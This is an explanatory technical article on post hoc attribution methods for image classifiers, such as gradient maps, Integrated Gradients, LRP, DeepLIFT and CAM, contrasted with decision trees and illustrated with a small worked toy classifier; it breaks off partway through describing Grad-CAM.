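# Attribution Maps for Image Classifiers, Compared with Decision Trees and Rule-Based Models

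## What an image classifier computes and what counts as explaining it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "sports car". Most classifiers that label photographs accurately are neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule that such a network follows, and the network returns no reason with its label. Some researchers therefore compute an explanation afterwards, often an attribution map, which marks the parts of the picture that raised or lowered the classifier's output. Others build models simple enough for a person to follow step by step, such as decision trees and lists of if-then rules. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what a classifier computes and what a person who asks "why this label?" wants to find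 out.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel is one number for brightness or, in a colour image, three numbers for red, green and blue, so a colour image 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score (also called the logit) for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing image classifiers, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, so a network trained on it produces 1,000 scores for every image.

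The simplest way to get a score is to multiply each pixel by a fixed number, its weight, add up the results, and add a constant, the bias. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write this linear score for class c as

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

where I is the image as a list of numbers, w_c the list of weights and b_c the bias. A linear classifier is easy to read, because a pixel with a weight of 3 adds three times its brightness to the score in every image. It is also poor at recognising photographs. A dog can stand anywhere in the frame, and no single pixel is evidence of a dog.

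Many classifiers report probabilities, which they compute from the scores with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where the sum is over all classes k. If the scores are 4 for husky, 2 for Shih-tzu and 0 for flute, the husky probability is about 87%. If the Shih-tzu score dropped to 0, the husky probability would rise to about 96%, even though the husky score had not changed. Simonyan and colleagues worked with scores because a method that tracks the probability can pick up changes in the other classes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, also treat the score as the quantity to explain. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, instead compute their measures of map quality from probabilities, which they consider easier to interpret.

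A neural network computes weighted sums in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Weighted sums of weighted sums reduce to a single weighted sum, so the network applies a nonlinear function between layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, one pixel's effect on the score can depend on the other pixels' values.

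In a convolutional network, most layers compute their sums over small neighbourhoods. A filter, which is a small grid of weights (5 by 5, say), slides across the image and produces one number at each position. These numbers form a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. The filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image would need 10,000. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A final layer turns the last feature maps into class scores. A person can learn very little about such a network by reading its weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) noted that the field had little insight into why these models worked so well, and introduced a technique for finding the input patterns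 that excite individual feature maps.

The other common design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch embedding, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

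Layers of self-attention then mix these vectors. For each vector, a layer computes how well it matches every vector in the sequence, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to blend in information from the whole sequence. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the cycle repeats (12 times in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe). Finally, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token. Self-attention can connect opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a neighbourhood. However, a convolutional network has information about which pixels are neighbours built into its design, and a vision transformer has to learn most of this from data.

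The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes and all the others stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the pixel's weight, which is the same for every image. In a network, it varies from image to image, partly because different images set different ReLUs to zero. Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient to approximate the score near a particular image I₀ as roughly w · I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all pixels in a single backward pass through the layers, and training uses the same method to work out how to adjust the weights. The approximation holds only for small changes, so a score can be flat around an image and still fall steeply when a whole region goes dark.

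### Three questions inside "why this label?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on the question, and "why did the classifier label this picture a husky?" can mean at least three different things.

Explaining a classifier's output can mean identifying which parts of the input mattered. Sarpong and Commey also ask how much each part mattered, and the answer they have in mind is a list of numbers, one for each pixel or region. An attribution map displays these numbers over the picture. It is often called a "saliency map" or "heatmap", though vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a map of where people look first. The question is still ambiguous, so a map is easy to misread if it is shown without the specific question it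 answers. Elisha and colleagues separate "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and point out that fur texture might distinguish the two breeds but have no bearing on why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

It can also mean "What would have changed the label?" Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, examined answers to this question for automated decisions about people, who may want to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. *Questioning the AI* (2020) includes a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems, and two of them are versions of this one. "How to be that" is about which changes, usually the smallest ones, would produce a different prediction, and "How to still be this" is about how far the input could change without changing the prediction.

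The person may instead want to know what generally leads the classifier to label an image "husky". *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists this as a "how" question about the whole model and suggests answering it with rules, a decision tree, or the overall impact of each feature.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A map that is brightest on the dog's face doesn't show whether the label would stay the same if the face were hidden, or what the network computes from the face. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a related distinction between explanations that identify the important inputs and explanations that include how the system used them, which requires information about its decision boundaries, where the label changes. It puts saliency maps in the first group. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models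 for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph.

Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation should achieve. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% contained any formal definition of an explanation's objective. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular class of method, reported by 70.6%, and those respondents named 16 different techniques. Just over half of the 34 said they chose a method partly for its ease of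 implementation or good documentation. The sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable, but they suggest that people often choose an attribution method because it is easy to use, whichever question they started with.

### Explaining afterwards, or by construction

An attribution map for a neural network is a post hoc explanation. It is computed after training, and the training did not require the model to be understandable to people. A model is interpretable by construction when its own computation is the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that such a model must be simple enough for people to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, associates transparent models with the question "how does the model work?" and post hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?"

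A decision tree with two questions is an example of a model that is interpretable by construction. Suppose each region of an image is either bright or dark, and the label is "yes" or "no".

1. Is region a bright? If so, the label is "yes". If not, go to question 2.
2. Is region b bright? If so, the label is "yes". If not, the label is "no".

An image's decision path is the list of conditions it meets between the first question (the root of the tree) and the label (a leaf). For an image with a dark and b bright, the path is "a is dark, b is bright, therefore yes". This path is both the whole computation and the reason for the label. The tree also shows that darkening b would change the label, and that one bright region, a or b, is enough for a yes. These explanations are read directly from the model, so nobody has to test whether they match it.

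This depends on the tree being small and its conditions being meaningful. Lipton's example of a readable condition is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A tree over raw pixels would have conditions like "pixel 30,112 is brighter than 0.4", which hardly anyone could use even though they are easy to read. Lipton also argues that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a stricter standard, simulatability, which requires that a person given the whole model and one input can work out the prediction without a computer. The study limits the depth of its standard decision trees to meet this requirement.

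A decision tree can be an interpretable model itself or a post hoc explanation of another model. For example, a small tree can be fitted to imitate a large network and serve as a surrogate model for it. *Questioning the AI* notes that such a tree can answer several kinds of user question but may fail to cover some inputs. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains, its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model computes, is always in question. However, Lipton observes that post hoc explanation can be applied to an opaque model without loss of predictive performance, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that many modern models have no known interpretable alternative.

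### A classifier small enough to check by hand

With a real network, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, which makes it hard to see where a method goes wrong. A toy classifier avoids the problem. Take an image with three regions whose brightness values a, b and c each lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (fully bright). The score is

S(a, b, c) = min(1, a + b) + 0.5c

and the label is "yes" when the score is at least 1, otherwise "no". With only two labels, one score and a threshold are enough. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), the image with every region fully bright. Here a + b is 2, the cap reduces it to 1, and c adds 0.5, for a score of 1.5 and the label "yes".

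The capped term, min(1, a + b), is a very small neural network because it equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which uses a single ReLU. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with the same behaviour to illustrate saturation. Once the two inputs sum to more than 1, raising either one further does not change the output. The toy classifier adds region c, which contributes to the score at the same rate whatever a and b are.

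If every region is either fully dark or fully bright, there are eight possible images.

| a | b | Score with c dark | Score with c bright | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |

On these images the label is "yes" exactly when a or b is bright. If either is bright, the capped term is 1 and the score reaches the threshold without c. If both are dark, the capped term is 0 and c can add at most 0.5, which is below the threshold. So c moves the score by 0.5 in every row but never changes the label. The two-question tree gives the same eight labels without using c.

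The restriction to all-or-nothing brightness matters because c can decide the label when other pixels have intermediate values. Changing c from 0 to 1 in the image (0.4, 0.4, 0) raises the score from 0.8 to 1.3 and changes the label from "no" to "yes".

For the input (1, 1, 1), two of the three questions have exact answers. The general rule on all-or-nothing images is "a or b". To change the label, both a and b have to go dark, because either one alone keeps the score at or above 1. If they dim gradually while c stays bright, the label switches when a + b drops below 0.5. The third question, which regions mattered and by how much, is harder. Regions a and b share a contribution of 1 that either could have supplied alone, and the formula does not determine how to divide it between them. Region c adds 0.5 to the score but makes no difference to the label on all-or-nothing images, so how much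 credit it deserves depends on whether one is explaining the score or the label.

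## Attribution by gradients and by relevance passed back through the layers

Many attribution methods use backpropagation to carry information from a class score back to every pixel. They differ in what they send back through the layers and in how they change it along the way. On the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), where either a or b could have supplied the same contribution to the score, the methods divide the credit differently.

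### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in the image and drop the signs. For a colour image, they keep the largest of each pixel's three values:

M_ij = max_k |∂S_c/∂I_ijk|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k is the colour channel. A high value marks a pixel where a small adjustment would change the score a lot.

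The same team used gradient maps to find objects. They sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of the map and the background's from the bottom 30%, used these colours to separate the two, and drew a box around the resulting object region. With five guesses allowed per image, the method was wrong on 46.4% of the test images in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. The winning entry, which was trained on labelled boxes, was wrong on 29.9%. The gradient is therefore clearly related to where the object is, but good localization does not show that the map matches what the network computes.

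Dropping the signs of the gradients is optional. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for doing so, which is that the sign can depend on the scene. If a network recognises balls, brightening a white ball on a dark background raises the score, while brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers it. Absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white. The paper also caps the largest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Maps made from the same gradients can therefore look different depending on these choices.

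For the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). Because a + b is already above the cap, both regions are saturated, and the map leaves them blank even though together they supply two-thirds of the score. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it is a mistake to read it as showing which regions produced the score.

### Changing the rule at each ReLU

The gradient stops at any ReLU that received a negative input on the forward pass. The deconvolution method of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* instead ignores the forward pass at the ReLU and blocks the backward signal whenever that signal is negative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two methods otherwise perform essentially the same computation. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules in a method called guided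 backpropagation.

| Forward input to the ReLU | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | passes | passes | passes |
| positive | negative | passes | blocked | blocked |
| negative | positive | blocked | passes | blocked |
| negative | negative | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, the kind of layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. Deconvolution uses the recorded positions of those maxima, so it produced no recognisable structure for the network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp images with or without pooling. Springenberg and colleagues pointed out that neither method computes a true gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues add that both can miss inputs that lower the score, because they discard negative signals.

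The sharpness of guided backpropagation maps turned out to be misleading. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a map that reflects its weights should look like noise. They proved that the gradient map does become noise when the network has enough filters, but that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the class chosen.

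For each patch of the image, only the filters that match it positively stay active on the forward pass. The average of these filters points in the direction of the patch, because their components in other directions cancel. The map at that patch is a weighted sum of the active filters, with weights that come from the layer above. For the ordinary gradient, these weights are as often negative as positive, so the patch cancels out as well. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the sum approaches a multiple of the patch. Because this happens at every patch, the map reproduces the image.

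The effect is strong when filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a close reconstruction needs at most about a thousand filters if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In a network whose hidden units each see the entire image, guided backpropagation produced only noise with 4,096 units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, the reconstruction was worse than with a convolutional layer of 64 filters. Deconvolution behaves like guided backpropagation when the network has max-pooling, because pooling mostly selects filters with a positive match.

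The proof covers random weights, and its extension to trained networks relies on approximations and experiments, mostly with VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. Training makes the early filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out and the reconstruction is only partial. This filtering hardly depends on the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than the corresponding maps from guided backpropagation or deconvolution. An imperceptible change to a panda picture that made the network label it "busby" (a tall fur hat) altered the gradient map a great deal but barely altered the other two. Replacing the trained weights in the final layers with random ones also left guided backpropagation's map almost the same. The method failed later randomization tests too, so a crisp outline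 in one of its maps is mainly evidence about the edges in the photograph.

RectGrad, a later method, also filters at the ReLU but uses a different criterion. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that RectGrad multiplies each unit's activation by its backward signal and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold. RectGrad's designers suspected that much of the noise in gradient maps comes from irrelevant features that produce small positive activations.

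### Gradient times input

In a linear classifier, a pixel contributes its weight times its brightness. Multiplying the gradient by the input extends this to networks:

A_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

At (0.4, 0.4, 0), where the toy classifier is not saturated, the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0), which sums to the score of 0.8. At (1, 1, 1) the result is (0, 0, 0.5), so the multiplication does not fix saturation.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also means that a pixel with value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if 0 encodes black, a map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Edges in the photograph also appear in the product even if the gradient has none, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

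Shrikumar and colleagues describe another artefact of gradient times input, in which a tiny change in the input makes the attribution jump. Their example is a single unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, the attribution is 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but x receives a contribution of 10.01 and the bias a contribution of −10.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues moved a picture along a line so short that its two ends looked identical, and the gradient at a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the gradient maps:

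M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

In the SmoothGrad paper's tests on an ImageNet network, the maps looked best when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. SmoothGrad can also smooth the maps of other gradient methods. With n samples, it needs n backward passes, while the gradient map needs one.

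The SmoothGrad team judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images, since nobody knew what the correct maps were. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but that doesn't show they are more faithful to the network. The team conjectured that the speckle in plain gradients may be meaningless local variation. They also allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging removes accurate information from the map.

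Smoothing fixes saturation only if the noise is large enough to move samples out of the flat region. In the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), noise with σ = 0.2 brings a + b below 1 in about one sample in 5,000, so the averaged gradient is still almost exactly (0, 0, 0.5).

*AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies another weakness, which is that the added noise can push pixel values outside their fixed range. At (1, 1, 1), every region is already at its maximum, so in seven out of eight noisy copies at least one region exceeds it. *AdaptGrad* calls the resulting error inherent noise, reports a proportion as high as 12.62% in one experiment, and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it.

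### Integrated Gradients

A saturated feature has a flat gradient at the image itself, but the gradient was not flat everywhere on the way up. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this in a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", and moves in a straight line to the image x, collecting gradients on the way:

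IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The baseline is often a black image, in which case the photograph fades in from black along the path. In the toy classifier, the path from black to (1, 1, 1) passes through the points (α, α, α). While α is below 0.5, a + b is below 1 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). Once α is above 0.5, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). The average over the path is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each region's brightness changes by 1, so multiplying by that change leaves the average the same. Regions a and b now receive credit, and the three attributions sum to 1.5, the full score.

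Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that for any image and baseline, the attributions add up to the score at the image minus the score at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path from the baseline to the image, and it holds for ReLU networks even though their gradients are discontinuous.

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line, and completeness can be used to check the calculation. With five equally spaced points (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the toy attributions are (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which sum to 1.3, so five points are too few. With 25 points they are (0.48, 0.48, 0.5) and sum to 1.46. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the total that completeness requires.

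They chose the method for its formal properties, or axioms.

- **Sensitivity**: if the image and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero.
- **Dummy**: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
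- **Implementation invariance**: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- **Linearity**: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a voting ensemble as a case where one would want this.
- **Symmetry**: two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values, in both the image and the baseline, get equal attributions.

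Citing an earlier result from the economics of cost sharing, Sundararajan and colleagues state that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry. In the toy example, the classifier fixes the total credit at 1, but the choice of path determines how a and b share it. If a brightens fully before b starts, a gets 1 and b gets 0, and if b goes first, the credit reverses. The straight line brightens them together and splits the credit evenly.

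Integrated Gradients is not the only method that satisfies these axioms, because averaging over several paths does too. The Shapley value from game theory, for example, averages over every order in which the features could be switched on. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They favour Integrated Gradients partly because it takes less computation, since a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels and far too many orderings to try.

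They turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. The reason is fair, but Wang and colleagues caution that axioms may not be enough for a meaningful explanation. An image can satisfy every condition above and still get a map that depends on how the network responds to photographs at 10% brightness, which may not have been in its training data. A later theorem on complete and linear methods also limits what one can infer from their maps.

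### What to use as a baseline

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions only once a baseline is chosen. The table gives Integrated Gradients attributions for the same toy image, (1, 1, 1), from four uniform baselines.

| Baseline brightness | Score at baseline | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
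| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (white) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are complete. From mid-grey, a + b already equals 1 at the start, so the entire path lies in the flat region and a and b receive zero attribution, as they did with the plain gradient. The rows explain different things, such as why the score is higher than for a black image or why it is higher than for a grey one, so readers can't tell what a map explains if it is published without its baseline.

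Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the classifier's output is near zero. A near-zero output is not enough by itself, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered slightly until the output for "elephant" was zero, and attributions measured from it would include traces of the microscope. A black image meets both conditions for many object classifiers. Random noise can too, though they found that black may give cleaner edges.

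With a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero wherever the image is black, so the black ball disappears from the map here too. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including the average image, a blurred copy of the image, and samples from the training data, over which the attributions are averaged. A blurred copy gives credit mainly to detail that blurring removes, so large patches of uniform colour get little. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", which makes the choice depend on the user's question and on knowledge of the subject.

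### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the score itself, calls it relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) × R_j

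where x_i is the activation of input i, w_ij is the weight from i to unit j, and R_j is the relevance of unit j.

Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and −1. The contributions are 2 and −1, so the output is 1. If the unit has relevance 1, the first input receives 2/1 × 1 = 2 and the second receives −1/1 × 1 = −1. The second share is negative because that input lowered the output. The two shares add up to 1, the unit's relevance. When every layer preserves the total this way, the pixel attributions sum to the score.

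In a convolutional layer, neighbourhoods overlap, so one input receives a share of relevance from many outputs. With a 5-by-5 filter that moves one pixel at a time, for example, an input away from the border contributes to 25 positions in every feature map and receives relevance from each. The ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. Attention layers in vision transformers multiply activations by one another, so they need their own relevance rules.

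The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With inputs 2 and 1.9 and the same weights, the sum is 0.1. If the layers above have given this unit a relevance of 1, its inputs receive 20 and −19. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.1, the shares become 10 and −9.5. These are smaller, but they sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost and completeness no longer holds.

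*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input when every activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for ε-LRP in ReLU networks without biases. The basic rule therefore has the same saturation problem as the gradient. In networks with biases, the result depends on whether the rule assigns some relevance to the bias, as if it were another input, or gives that share to the real inputs.

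### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it passes back differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the image and records how much each unit's value changed between them. For a ReLU, the main rule (called Rescale) divides the change in output by the change in input:

m = Δoutput / Δinput

This ratio, called the multiplier, replaces the gradient. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the ordinary weights. As in backpropagation, the method multiplies these numbers along each path from a pixel to the score, then adds the products. The pixel's attribution is this total times the pixel's change from the baseline.

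The toy classifier's ReLU computes max(0, 1 − a − b). Between the black baseline and (1, 1, 1), its input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is 0. Region a enters the ReLU with weight −1 and the ReLU's output enters the score with weight −1, so the attribution of a is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = 0.5. Regions b and c also get 0.5. These attributions match those of Integrated Gradients but take a single backward pass. The multiplier also removes the jump in attribution for max(0, x − 10). From a baseline of 0, an input of 10.01 gets an attribution of 0.01.

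Rescale can hide an input that matters. On min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3, it gives all the credit to the smaller one, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs are relevant to a minimum, and they offer a second rule, RevealCancel. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that RevealCancel separates the positive and negative changes entering a unit, measures the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part, and averages the two effects. In this example, RevealCancel gives each input 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

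DeepLIFT and LRP can both give different attributions to two networks that always produce the same output. The toy classifier makes this easy to check for LRP, because a network can compute its capped term in two ways:

Network A: 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) + 0.5c

Network B: max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1) + 0.5c

They agree on every possible image. The table compares their attributions for (a, b, c) at (1, 1, 1), with a black baseline where the method needs one.

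| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| LRP, biases left out | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In network A, LRP gives region c the entire score of 1.5, although c can never add more than 0.5. LRP's attributions sum to the score in both networks, so attributions can have the correct total without dividing the score sensibly among the regions.

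DeepLIFT passes this test but can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair, with inputs 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The chain rule makes gradients independent of how a network breaks up its calculation, but it does not generally hold for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses. Someone explaining the function needs the two answers to agree, while someone studying the network's internal calculation may accept the difference.

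### What current variants repair

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) describe plain gradients and Integrated Gradients as especially popular for image classifiers, but often noisy and unstable. Most attempts to fix these problems change the attribution method rather than the classifier.

Some variants of Integrated Gradients change the path. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey includes Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts its path to avoid noisy gradients on the straight line, and Blur Integrated Gradients, which moves from a heavily blurred image to the sharp one, so it needs no black baseline. Other methods extend SmoothGrad. NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad (*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, 2024). These variants address speckle or the arbitrary baseline,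 but a user still has to choose a path, a noise level or a starting image.

Bhusal and colleagues change the classifier by using adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to provoke errors, and by adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training made gradient maps concentrate more strongly on a few pixels, raising a measure of this concentration from 0.49 to 0.68. However, the maps became less stable relative to changes in the scores. Blurring recovered over half of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

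Together, the two changes that made the maps cleaner lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so its maps cannot explain the original classifier's decisions.

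## Attribution from feature maps and attention

Gradient methods that trace the score back to the pixels produce detailed but often speckled maps. Class activation mapping and its successors stop at the network's last feature maps and estimate how much each position contributed to the score. Some methods for vision transformers start from the attention weights instead.

### Class activation mapping

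Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for convolutional networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps. Global average pooling reduces each map to one number, its average over all positions, and a single linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. If f_k(x, y) is the value of map k at position (x, y), and w_k is the weight from map k to class c, the score is

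S_c = Σ_k w_k Σ_xy f_k(x, y) = Σ_xy Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

Zhou and colleagues write the average as a sum, because dividing by the number of positions only rescales the weights, and they set the bias to zero. The second form of the equation adds the same terms in a different order, which turns the score into a total over positions. Each position's share is

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

These shares, enlarged to the size of the image, are the attribution map. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

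The reordering works only because pooling treats every position alike and the linear layer comes directly after it. Networks such as AlexNet and VGG end in several fully connected layers, which give each position its own weights and apply ReLUs in between. In such a network, a feature map has no single weight, and the score is not a sum over positions. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers of several networks with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, then trained the altered networks further on ImageNet. The maps explain these altered networks rather than the originals. The changes raised VGG's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

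Taking each feature map's maximum instead of its average gave similar classification accuracy but slightly worse localization. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that low values anywhere on an object reduce the average, so training rewards a network for responding to the whole object. The maximum depends on only one position, so the network can get a high value by responding to a single distinctive part.

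CAM's values add up to the score, which is a form of completeness, but for positions in the last feature maps rather than for pixels. The value at one position depends on an area of the image called its receptive field, which in a deep network can be much larger than the square the position covers on the enlarged map. Laying the map over the photograph assumes that each value mostly reflects the pixels directly underneath.

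### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes CAM's need for special final layers. It replaces each of CAM's learned weights with an average gradient, which can be computed for any differentiable network. The method has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in the last feature maps, and average it over each map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij. Here A^k is the kth feature map and Z is its number of positions.
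2. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results: Σ_k α_k A^k.
3. Keep the positive part: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

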